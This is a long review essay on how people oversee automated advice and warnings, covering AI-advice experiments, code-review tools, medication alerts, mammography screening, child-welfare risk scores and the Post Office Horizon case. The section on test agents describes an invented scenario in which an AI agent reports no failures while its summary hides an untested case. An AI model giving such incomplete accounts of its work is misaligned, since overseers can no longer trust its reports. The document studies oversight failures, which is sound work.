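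In signal detection terms, the highlighting moved people's thresholds without improving their sensitivity. An organisation that looked only at the gap between men's and women's error rates would wrongly conclude that highlighting gendered words had helped overseers find the AI's mistakes, when it had only changed which mistakes people made. Highlighting job-related words is more worrying, because it made a biased set of suggestions look legitimate. This could happen without the vendor intending it, since a system can treat men and women differently without using any obviously gendered word.

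Explanations in full sentences do not seem to help people judge when to follow an AI's advice. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older language model, and most also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style made people more accurate than the prediction alone. People who read explanations followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They did so even though the AI was right only about 70% of the time and they learned after every decision whether their own answer was correct.

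Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations greatly improved people's ability to detect deception, but they also cite a review that found no significant gain in accuracy in most studies. Even a gain can be misleading. If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, an explanation that merely makes people follow its advice more often will raise their accuracy, but it will also make them worse at catching the AI's errors, which is what the organisation needs an overseer to do.

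### Too little use of good advice

Making people rely less on AI, as cognitive forcing is meant to do, would be the wrong aim for the radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring explains that more than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with an AI that was better than about three-quarters of them. Most would have become more accurate if they had copied its predictions, but on average, seeing the predictions did not improve their accuracy.

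The radiologists' assessments moved towards the AI's predictions. The radiologists became more accurate when those predictions were confident, especially that a patient did not have a disease. When the predictions were uncertain, the radiologists became less accurate than they were without the AI, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray.

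Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist notices a shadow that triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a chance of 25 per cent. The AI then reports that the image triples the odds of pneumonia. If it is responding to the same shadow, the chance is still 25 per cent. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice triples the odds again to 9 to 9, or a chance of 50 per cent.

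In another experiment, Moehring and his colleagues gave fact-checkers an AI that estimated how likely a statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse with its help than the AI would have done alone. They sometimes overruled it even when it gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. Moehring attributes this mainly to overconfidence, because the fact-checkers acted as if their own information were much better than it was. The radiologists, in contrast, judged the quality of their own information roughly correctly but underestimated the AI.

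The fact-checkers and the radiologists probably need different help. The fact-checkers might improve if they saw a record of their own mistakes, and the radiologists might improve if they saw the AI's record next to theirs. An organisation that knows only how often its overseers overrule a system cannot tell which kind of help they need. It also cannot tell whether they overrule the system too often unless it knows how often the system is right.

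Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. Using the AI alone would suit cases in which it is confident and usually right. But it would also remove the radiologist who might notice a failure in those cases, so the hospital would need another way to discover that the AI had stopped working.

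### When people and AI do better together

The radiologists' result is fairly typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred mainly when people made decisions, and results were better when they created something, such as a text.

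Combinations also tended to succeed when people were better than the AI at the start, and to fail when the AI was better. In one bird-recognition task, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 and both together 69. Someone who knows birds well can probably also tell when the AI has got one wrong, but people who can hardly recognise a fake review have little to go on when deciding whether to overrule the AI.

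Meyer and Kuchar calculated what a person and a device could achieve together if the person combined the evidence perfectly, in which case the pair should never do worse than the better of the two alone. People in the experiments fell short of that. Someone in the hotel-review task would have gained 4 percentage points by always agreeing with the AI.

But the better of the person and the AI working alone is not always the right standard. If an organisation has decided that a person must make the final decision, it needs to know whether the AI improves that person's decisions, and on average it does. A fairness monitor could not make the decision alone, because it does not assess who should get a PhD place.

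As AI improves, people can add less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online volunteers with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The AI answered 69 per cent of the questions correctly, and the volunteers' majority answer was correct on 50 per cent. The AI was wrong and the volunteers right on only 8.9 per cent, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have added 8.9 percentage points to the AI's score. The method tested added 0.4. It sent questions to people when the AI's confidence was low, but that confidence was often just as high when the AI was wrong.

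Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, which might encourage them to compare the answers instead of just accepting one. On questions where the AI was least sure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. This was slightly above the AI's own 37.7, a lead equivalent to less than one of the 122 test questions. People improved by 17 percentage points where the AI was right but by only 5 where it was wrong, a gain that could be chance, so two answers helped people mostly in the same way as one good answer would have.

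A better AI can also lead people to make less effort, apart from any skills they lose over time. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs. According to the summary in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a better one they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

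Kaya and Bogers found a more successful combination of recruiters and AI at Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters who looked through an AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates produced lists that were fairer to women and men than either the AI's suggestions or the lists of recruiters who skipped the suggestions. The recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so the vacancies where they used them may have differed in other ways from the rest. Unlike the professionals in the European Commission's experiment, the recruiters could not see a candidate's gender on the screen, and they had to continue the search, not just approve or reject what the AI had found.

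### Evidence instead of a verdict

A monitor can give Unica a verdict on Alexa's score, such as a flag or a rating of −3, or material for her own judgement, such as the constructed applicant and his score. Most of the experiments on advice tested verdicts, sometimes with an explanation. One useful comparison comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who also gave their radiologists background information about the patients that the AI did not have. This information improved the radiologists' assessments on average, while the AI's predictions did not.

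A plausible reason for the difference would also apply to audits, although a patient's background is not an audit result. The radiologists could already see the X-ray the AI used for its prediction, but the X-ray did not show the patient's background. Moehring suggests training AI systems to focus on what people are not already looking at. Unica's monitor does something similar when it shows her the score of a person who never applied, which she could not have found in Alexa's file.

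Showing people evidence next to a verdict may not be enough. The Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers, and the European recruiters could see the two minuses for being a woman. But both groups also saw a suggested mark or grade, and many of their decisions remained wrong or biased. An experiment could test whether the verdict is to blame by giving some overseers the flag together with the constructed applicant, and others only the two files and the two scores. The second group would have to work out whether anything was wrong. They would probably need more time, and with 4,096 applicants, Unica would still need the monitor to choose which pairs to show her.

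Xu and colleagues had an AI divide difficult questions into smaller ones and answer them all. People then worked on the ones the AI was unsure about, with its proposed answers in view, and the AI combined the results into one answer. Compared with people working without help, accuracy was 10 percentage points higher on questions that required searching for facts, 25 points higher on long reading passages and 18 points higher on very difficult exam questions. Each figure comes from a set of no more than about 30 questions.

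The method brought no improvement on the questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suspect this was because the AI asked people what a conversation was about rather than whether someone in it was being deceptive. People could then answer every small question correctly and still miss the deception.

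## Records from warning systems in daily use

Most of the experiments show how people respond to advice over a short session. Someone who works with a warning system every day may learn when it is usually wrong, or get into the habit of dismissing it. Software companies, hospitals and public agencies keep records that show some of this. They usually record what a person did after a warning, but much less often whether that was right. The warnings also were not randomly assigned, so people who received one kind may have differed in other ways from those who received another.

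### Faults in software

Static analysis tools examine a program's code without running it and warn developers about likely faults. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes how the company introduced one such tool, Infer, in the 2010s. At first, Infer checked all the code for Facebook's Android app every night. The team that built it reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to solve them. The developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer check each code change when a developer submitted it for review, and post its warnings next to colleagues' comments. Developers fixed more than 70 per cent of the problems it reported this way.

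The team believed that fewer than 20 per cent of the warnings were false alarms under either arrangement, so false alarms don't explain the difference. The developers had two explanations. A warning from the nightly list interrupted their current work, and it often concerned code that had little to do with that work. During code review, they already had the relevant code in mind.

However, the two arrangements also reported different faults. The nightly list covered the whole app, including old code, while the warnings during review normally covered only faults introduced by the new change. In a survey reported in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, developers thought 74 per cent of the problems that appeared while they were first building a program were real, compared with 21 per cent of those in Google's existing code. Testing and review had probably already caught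 most of the serious faults in the existing code. Some of Facebook's improvement may therefore have come from reporting more important faults rather than from better timing. A fairer test would have sent half of the new warnings immediately and the other half overnight.

Google had also tried nightly checks. In 2006 it set up a web page listing the results, but the page got little use. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings, reviewing 3,954 but fixing only 640, or 16 per cent. Many of the others were real faults that did not seem worth fixing.

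Google later showed warnings during code review, with one button for "Please fix" and another for "Not useful". If "Not useful" clicks for a check passed 10 per cent, the team switched the check off until its author improved it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and "Not useful" clicks came to about 250.

This rule measures whether developers like a warning, not whether it is correct. One check told developers they had given a text-formatting function more values than it could use. About once a week, someone complained that the check was wrong. It was right every time, because the function recognised only one type of placeholder and the developers had used others. The team added this fact to the message and the complaints stopped. If Google had only counted clicks, it might have dropped a correct check because its message was badly written.

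The 10 per cent limit would also be too strict for some purposes. Facebook tolerated more false alarms for security faults, where a missed fault could do more harm. In the earlier invented example, three-quarters of the fairness monitor's flags were false alarms, so the monitor would have failed Google's test even though it found 16 of the 20 errors.

### AI reviewers and test agents

Developers now also receive comments from AI systems that review code, but it is hard to tell how useful these comments are. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied comments by CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer, on GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. Developers rejected 56.3 per cent of the comments, accepted 36.4 per cent and discussed the rest. But Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found that people had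 resolved about 71 per cent of the comments by three other AI reviewers.

The studies covered different tools and also recorded outcomes differently. Lin and colleagues included only the comments that developers had answered, 31,073 out of 332,693. A developer who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying, while one who disagrees has more reason to reply, so the rejection rate for all comments could be lower than the rate for answered ones. Cynthia and colleagues mostly relied on whether someone had marked the discussion as resolved, which people can also do after deciding to ignore the comment.

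A third measure is whether a developer later changed the flagged line. By this measure, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 59.2 per cent of human reviewers' suggestions for improving code and 16.8 per cent of AI reviewers' suggestions. However, developers sometimes change a line for unrelated reasons, and a change does not necessarily repair the fault.

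Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested a similar measure on artificial programs with known faults. The measure counted a fault as resolved once someone had changed the line under the comment. In 73 per cent of the instances where the fault remained, the measure reported it as resolved. The rate may be much lower in real projects. Still, an organisation that reports how many warnings its staff have "resolved" should test at least a sample to see whether the faults have gone. It should test again after later changes, because altering one part of a program can break a repair in another.

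AI programs called test agents can now carry out much of the testing as well. They can decide what to test, write and run the tests, and summarise the results. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve ways engineers might rely on such agents too much. For example, they might accept the agent's idea of the correct result, assume that a second agent has finished a task the first one gave it, or expect the agent to ask for help whenever it needs it. In Enoiu's invented scenario, one agent hands part of the testing of an industrial control system to another, which reports no failures. The second agent has tested only simple combinations of inputs, and the summary does not show that an important case remains untested.

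Enoiu lists possibilities but gives no case studies to show how often they occur. There is some evidence for a related mistake. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers who supervised AI agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automated checks of single parts of a program. This assumption is especially risky when the same agent wrote the code and the tests, since it may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times.

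In some cases, a language model reads the results of static analysis before any person does. As described earlier, Liu and Gao found that false assurances misled such models more than false alarms did. During the audit, one model disputed false alarms in 80 per cent of its answers but false assurances in only 28 per cent. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances. The model could therefore usually find the mistake in a false assurance, but it often did not check for one during the audit.

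Moving the check into a separate step raised this model's accuracy on new code accompanied by false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent. A second model improved by half as much, which could be due to chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify seemed even more effective at first, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated the test on other code. An organisation could test the same arrangement with people by making one person responsible for checking the statement that a test found no problems before another person relies on it.

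People may have less time for such checks than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts the comments that human reviewers made per thousand lines of code in public AI research projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes written with AI, and to 46 per cent for other changes. The code may have improved, or AI reviewers may have taken over the routine comments, but human reviewers may also be reading each line less carefully.

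### Medication alerts

Hospital software warns clinicians about allergies, unsuitable doses and drugs that interact badly. Clinicians override most of these alerts and continue with the prescription. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95 per cent of 4.4 million alerts. Even for very severe drug interactions, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*.

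Overriding an alert can be the right decision, for instance if the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, compares how often clinicians overrode alerts with how often expert reviewers considered the overrides appropriate. The table gives the lowest and highest figures from these studies.

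| Type of alert | Overridden (%) | Overrides judged appropriate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95 | 63–100 |
| Drug interaction | 56–96 | 0–95 |
| Dose | 82–97 | 44–89 |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2–87 | 14–57 |
| Kidney problems | 74–97 | 27–88 |

Expert reviewers in the same study mostly agreed with one another, so careless judging probably doesn't explain the wide ranges. The hospitals used different alerts for different patients, and a single average would hide these differences. Even overriding 90 per cent of alerts could be right if nine out of ten were unnecessary.

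Removing trivial alerts helps, but prescribers still override many of those that remain, sometimes inappropriately. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices that had tried to keep out unimportant warnings. Prescribers accepted 40 per cent of them. The researchers then assessed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2 per cent appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The share of inappropriate overrides may have been different among prescribers who overrode alerts less often.

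At the teaching hospital, one combination of two blood thinners caused about half of the alerts. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of those they reviewed. This suggests that most of the reviewed overrides were acceptable, although a pharmacist who makes no recommendation has not necessarily approved the prescription.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 alerts, but their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. If they did so, the alert may have protected the patient even though the hospital recorded it as overridden. The reason a doctor selects from a menu can't show whether the doctor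 monitored the patient, or would have done so without the alert.

Some records are even less informative. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review DUR alerts* covers an outpatient pharmacy service where 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts in the last three months of 2024, or about 1,270 each. For 89.4 per cent of the overrides, they clicked "Clinician Reviewed". They wrote an explanation for only 1.2 per cent of the overridden drug interaction alerts, all of which concerned severe interactions. Someone reading these records later could not tell whether a pharmacist had reviewed an alert carefully or overridden it by reflex.

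Researchers often blame alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding false alarms can become a habit, so clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. This is plausible, but O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found that studies did not measure alert fatigue consistently. A high override rate could come from fatigue or from bad alerts. The evidence for fatigue would be stronger if the same clinicians responded to fewer valid alerts as the total number of alerts rose.

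Some alerts are useless because they appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds doctors to check the list of medicines a new patient takes at home. Pharmacists have to complete part of the list first, so a doctor who opens it too early gets the reminder before the task is ready. The doctor would be right to dismiss it, but may then be quicker to dismiss it the next time.

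How hard an alert is to override does not show whether it is correct. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system intercepted 96.9 per cent of prescriptions with a mandatory alert, 54.2 per cent with a warning and about 1 per cent with a reminder. The hospital had set the levels according to the type of problem, so turning all the reminders into warnings would not necessarily raise their interception rate to 54 per cent.

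Clinicians accept some alerts much more often than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Prescribers accepted 63 per cent of them. The rate was 40 per cent for patients who had already taken such painkillers and, calculated from the published counts, 96 per cent for the rest. Prescribers probably accepted the alerts because they contained information they would not otherwise have considered, and overrode them when the patient seemed to have tolerated the drugs before. The two groups of patients may also have differed in age or illness, which could explain part of the gap.

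### A second look at mammograms

In Germany's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists independently examine each woman's X-rays. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when radiologists at 12 sites could use an AI system for this work. The study, known as PRAIM, included 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one radiologist used the AI system for 260,739 of them.

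The AI system had a "safety net" for the scans it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first assessed the scan without a warning. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious, the system showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then keep or change the assessment.

The safety net flagged 3,959 scans. The radiologists had already found many of them suspicious, so the alert appeared for only 2,233. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, or 48 per cent. The accepted alerts led to 541 women returning for tests, and 204 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers. This may overstate the effect, because each scan had a second reader who might have noticed some of the cancers.

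Nobody yet knew whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those women may have had cancers that doctors would find two or three years later, and Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow them up. Workplace records on omission errors usually have this weakness, but here researchers can at least use the rejected alerts to identify which cases to check.

Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after statistical adjustment. About 60% of the extra cancers were an early form confined to the milk ducts, which does not always become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was smaller and could be due to chance. Some of the extra diagnoses may therefore have led to unnecessary treatment.

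The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI system. The system labelled many scans as normal in the list of cases, and some radiologists read those scans with it and then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI system, given the radiologists involved and the AI's label.

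Before this adjustment, radiologists called back 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. After it, the figures were 37.4 and 38.3. The conclusion that AI found more cancers without calling back more women therefore depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but they could only adjust for differences they had measured or anticipated. Random assignment would have avoided this problem.

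Unlike the safety net, the "normal" label appeared before radiologists had examined the scan. They averaged 39 seconds on scans with this label and 67 seconds on the others. They still found 20 cancers among the scans labelled normal. Spending less time on these scans is sensible if the label is nearly always right, but the study could not yet count the cancers that both the AI system and the radiologists had missed.

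### Wrong scores for children at risk

A fault in a public agency's software gave researchers another way to see how people respond to mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a program has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The highest-risk cases are labeled "mandatory," and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

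For a time, the program treated some information in the county's database as missing and calculated wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases that carried the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake.

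Workers were better at correcting for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. They showed little sign of correcting for scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

The program did influence the workers, who investigated more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones after it was introduced. The share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. But they also had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. The fault affected the information that went into the score but not the records on the workers' screens, so a worker could find earlier reports that the program had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers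 had time to consult these records and had learned the job before the program existed. New employees might find it harder to judge a family without the score.

The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. A worker might hear an alarming account and decide to investigate without wondering why the score was so low. This would protect the child just as well, but the county would not learn that its software was broken. To find such faults, an agency needs to compare scores with decisions across many cases or ask workers to report scores that seem odd.

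Some recalculated scores also differed from the originals because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call, not because of the fault. If investigations uncovered some of that information, investigated cases would tend to get higher recalculated scores, and the workers would appear to have recognised a risk that only became known afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did, which seems reasonable, but the changes may still have made the workers look slightly more successful than they were.

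Workers seem to have been right to investigate many of the families whose scores were too low. Among the families they visited with displayed scores between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Nobody visited the families whose reports the workers had closed, so the records can't show how many children at risk the workers missed.

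### Working without the aid again

The call workers' earlier experience may have protected them, but people could lose the skills they gained from experience if they use an aid every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors got worse at working without AI after using it.

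In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for some other factors.

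This does not necessarily prove lost skill. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so the detection rate might have fallen anyway because of the season or other changes at the centres. Doctors may also have preferred to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, which would have left fewer adenomas to find in the remaining patients. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution and treats the result as a possible change in behaviour.

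Doctors may be less likely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months than to get used to waiting for a mark on the screen. If they are only searching less carefully, they might recover quickly once they know that the AI is off, but if they no longer recognise adenomas, they would need practice. A study could distinguish between these explanations by giving AI to randomly chosen doctors, then testing everyone on both live examinations and still images containing a known number of adenomas.

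### Comparing the settings

The share of false alarms alone does not predict whether people will act on a warning. Facebook's developers ignored a list in which at least four out of five warnings were thought to be right. The German radiologists accepted almost half of their alerts, although only about 9 per cent of the alerts they saw led to a cancer diagnosis. One reason may be that a missed cancer is much worse than most software faults, but the number of warnings may matter too. The radiologists saw about 20 alerts each in 20 months, while the American pharmacists overrode more than 1,200 each in three months. Unica could probably take three flags seriously even if two were false alarms, but she might treat 300 flags very differently.

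Warnings seem to work better when they reach people who are already thinking about the case and can still change the outcome, as Facebook's warnings during code review and the mammography alerts did. The radiologists had also committed to a judgement before seeing the alert, but this alone does not guarantee a good result, since it did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment. PRAIM did not test showing the alert before the first reading.

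The child-welfare workers had information that could contradict a wrong score. A radiologist who receives an alert has only the same X-rays, so the alert is mainly useful for directing attention to a particular area. Unica is between the two, because she can look up a university's reputation but cannot observe how an applicant would do in the programme.

Such information is of little use to someone who has no time to consult it. The radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on scans with a safety-net alert, compared with 16 seconds on those labelled normal. Some of the extra time may reflect harder scans, and none of these records separates the effect of time from the other differences. The university could isolate that effect by giving half of its overseers fewer applications per day, keeping the monitor and the share of flagged files the same, and planting the same altered applications in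 both groups.

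## Case reports: test results and the people who signed

Workplace records seldom show what a person knew or had the power to change. Court documents, public inquiries and investigative journalism can show this, because lawyers and reporters collect internal papers and question the people involved.

### The Post Office's error records

Around September 1999, the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed agents who ran local branches, regularly had to sign accounts that relied on Horizon's figures. If a branch's cash fell short of those figures, the Post Office usually demanded the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. According to The Independent, faulty software led to the wrongful conviction of about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015.

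Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had discovered faults before the Post Office introduced the system. A new version in 2010 also sometimes showed false gains and losses, and a number of employees at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this.

Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, which appears in the glossary to a court judgment, *Bates v Post Office Appendix 3* (High Court of Justice, 2019). When sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, the judge, Peter Fraser, examined internal documents from 2000 to 2018 about faults that Fujitsu knew of. His *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists the faults and the years they occurred. Fujitsu later described 29 of them to the Post Office in *The BED Report* (2021).

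Computer Weekly reports that, according to evidence at the trial, the Post Office had known about problems with the system and not told the sub-postmasters. Some of the most damaging evidence came from one of the Post Office's main witnesses, Fujitsu's chief architect for the system. The Post Office's lawyers ended up attacking the accuracy of his evidence.

Even rare errors matter here, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts each month and the software gets 99.9 per cent of the accounts right. The other ten accounts all show false shortfalls, and ten other sub-postmasters steal money in the same month. A prosecutor who believes that the software is always right will think all 20 sub-postmasters are thieves, although half of them are innocent.

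If an error log recorded when each fault occurred and what it did to the accounts, the prosecutor could lower that estimate to ten and also check whether a particular shortfall fitted a known fault. A description of errors has the same advantage over a bare error rate. However, a shortfall that matched nothing in the log could still have an innocent cause, because the log would contain only the faults that someone had found.

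A sub-postmaster could recount the cash and look through the receipts, but could not inspect the Horizon software. Fujitsu's engineers could, but the Post Office decided whom to prosecute. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or at least should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless went on treating Horizon's figures as reliable.

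The Post Office has brought no private prosecutions since 2015. Before giving his 2019 judgment, Fraser said he had "grave concerns" about the evidence of Fujitsu employees and would send a file to the director of public prosecutions. In 2021, the Court of Appeal held that Post Office prosecutions had been an abuse of process. But the inquiry's first volume deals mainly with the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, and it leaves the evidence about who knew of the faults to a later volume. The first volume therefore supports a finding about the organisation much better than one about what any individual prosecutor knew when approving a case.

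### An estimate of 16.6 days

In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. A program called nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer stopped paying. Medical notes from that time put her pain at the top of the scale and recorded that she could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

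Casey Ross and Bob Herman reconstructed the case in 2023 for the health news site STAT, in a series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing home care. naviHealth's assessments of Walter repeatedly referred to the estimate of 16.6 days. The company's medical directors are the doctors who make the final decision on coverage. Two days before the denial, one of them cited the estimate in asserting that Walter had recovered enough to lose coverage.

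This does not prove the estimate caused the denial, since the doctor might have reached the same conclusion without it. But it is hard to see why a prediction made at the start of her stay should count as evidence of her condition two weeks later, when her medical notes described that condition directly.

The doctor would have needed an audit result to decide how much weight to give nH Predict's estimate. For example, an audit could have measured how often patients like Walter need more time than the program predicts. naviHealth had published no study of the program's accuracy in use and did not share any internal tests. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients. Even if it perfectly predicted the median stay of similar patients, half of them would have stayed longer.

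Another weakness of the database is that it records when patients left, which may be before they were ready to leave. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. The program learns from those departure dates. Checking its predictions against later patients' departure dates would not reveal the problem, because those patients may also have left early for financial reasons. A useful audit would have to look at what happened to patients after they left.

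### Targets for staying close to the estimate

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020, after Walter lost her coverage. It was not her insurer. Ross and Herman then obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees about how naviHealth used the program under its new owner. The table sets their reporting beside the company's replies, which come from statements to them and from UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

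| | Reporting | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to stop paying | Doctors deferred to the estimate even when staff argued that a patient needed more time | Doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on the estimate |
| Target for length of stay | Within 3 per cent of the estimates in 2022 and 1 per cent in 2023 | The target is one of several measures, and supervisors do not apply it to individual patients |
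| Missing the target | Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal | Supervisors look into the reasons and consider many other factors |
| Reading the files | A supervisor said that one doctor was not necessarily reading everything | Doctors learn in training to read all the documents |

In its memorandum, UnitedHealth agrees with the other account that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. The estimate can therefore influence a case even if the doctor never looks at it. If a review is set a week earlier, the company can stop paying sooner and the patient has one week less to recover before being assessed.

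The coordinators could also prevent some wrong denials, because they could approve further care themselves. Denying it required one of the roughly 122 medical directors. But the target gave the roughly 2,000 coordinators a reason not to approve more care. One coordinator had 27 patients, and the program predicted a stay of 17 days for one of them. If that were typical, the estimates for all 27 would add up to 459 days, and a 1 per cent target would leave fewer than five extra days for the whole group.

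A nursing home association told the US Senate about a patient who was predicted by the program to stay 13.2 days but needed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Approving those 16 days would have taken more than three times the coordinator's allowance, unless other patients left early. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient who got worse could have helped a coordinator meet it.

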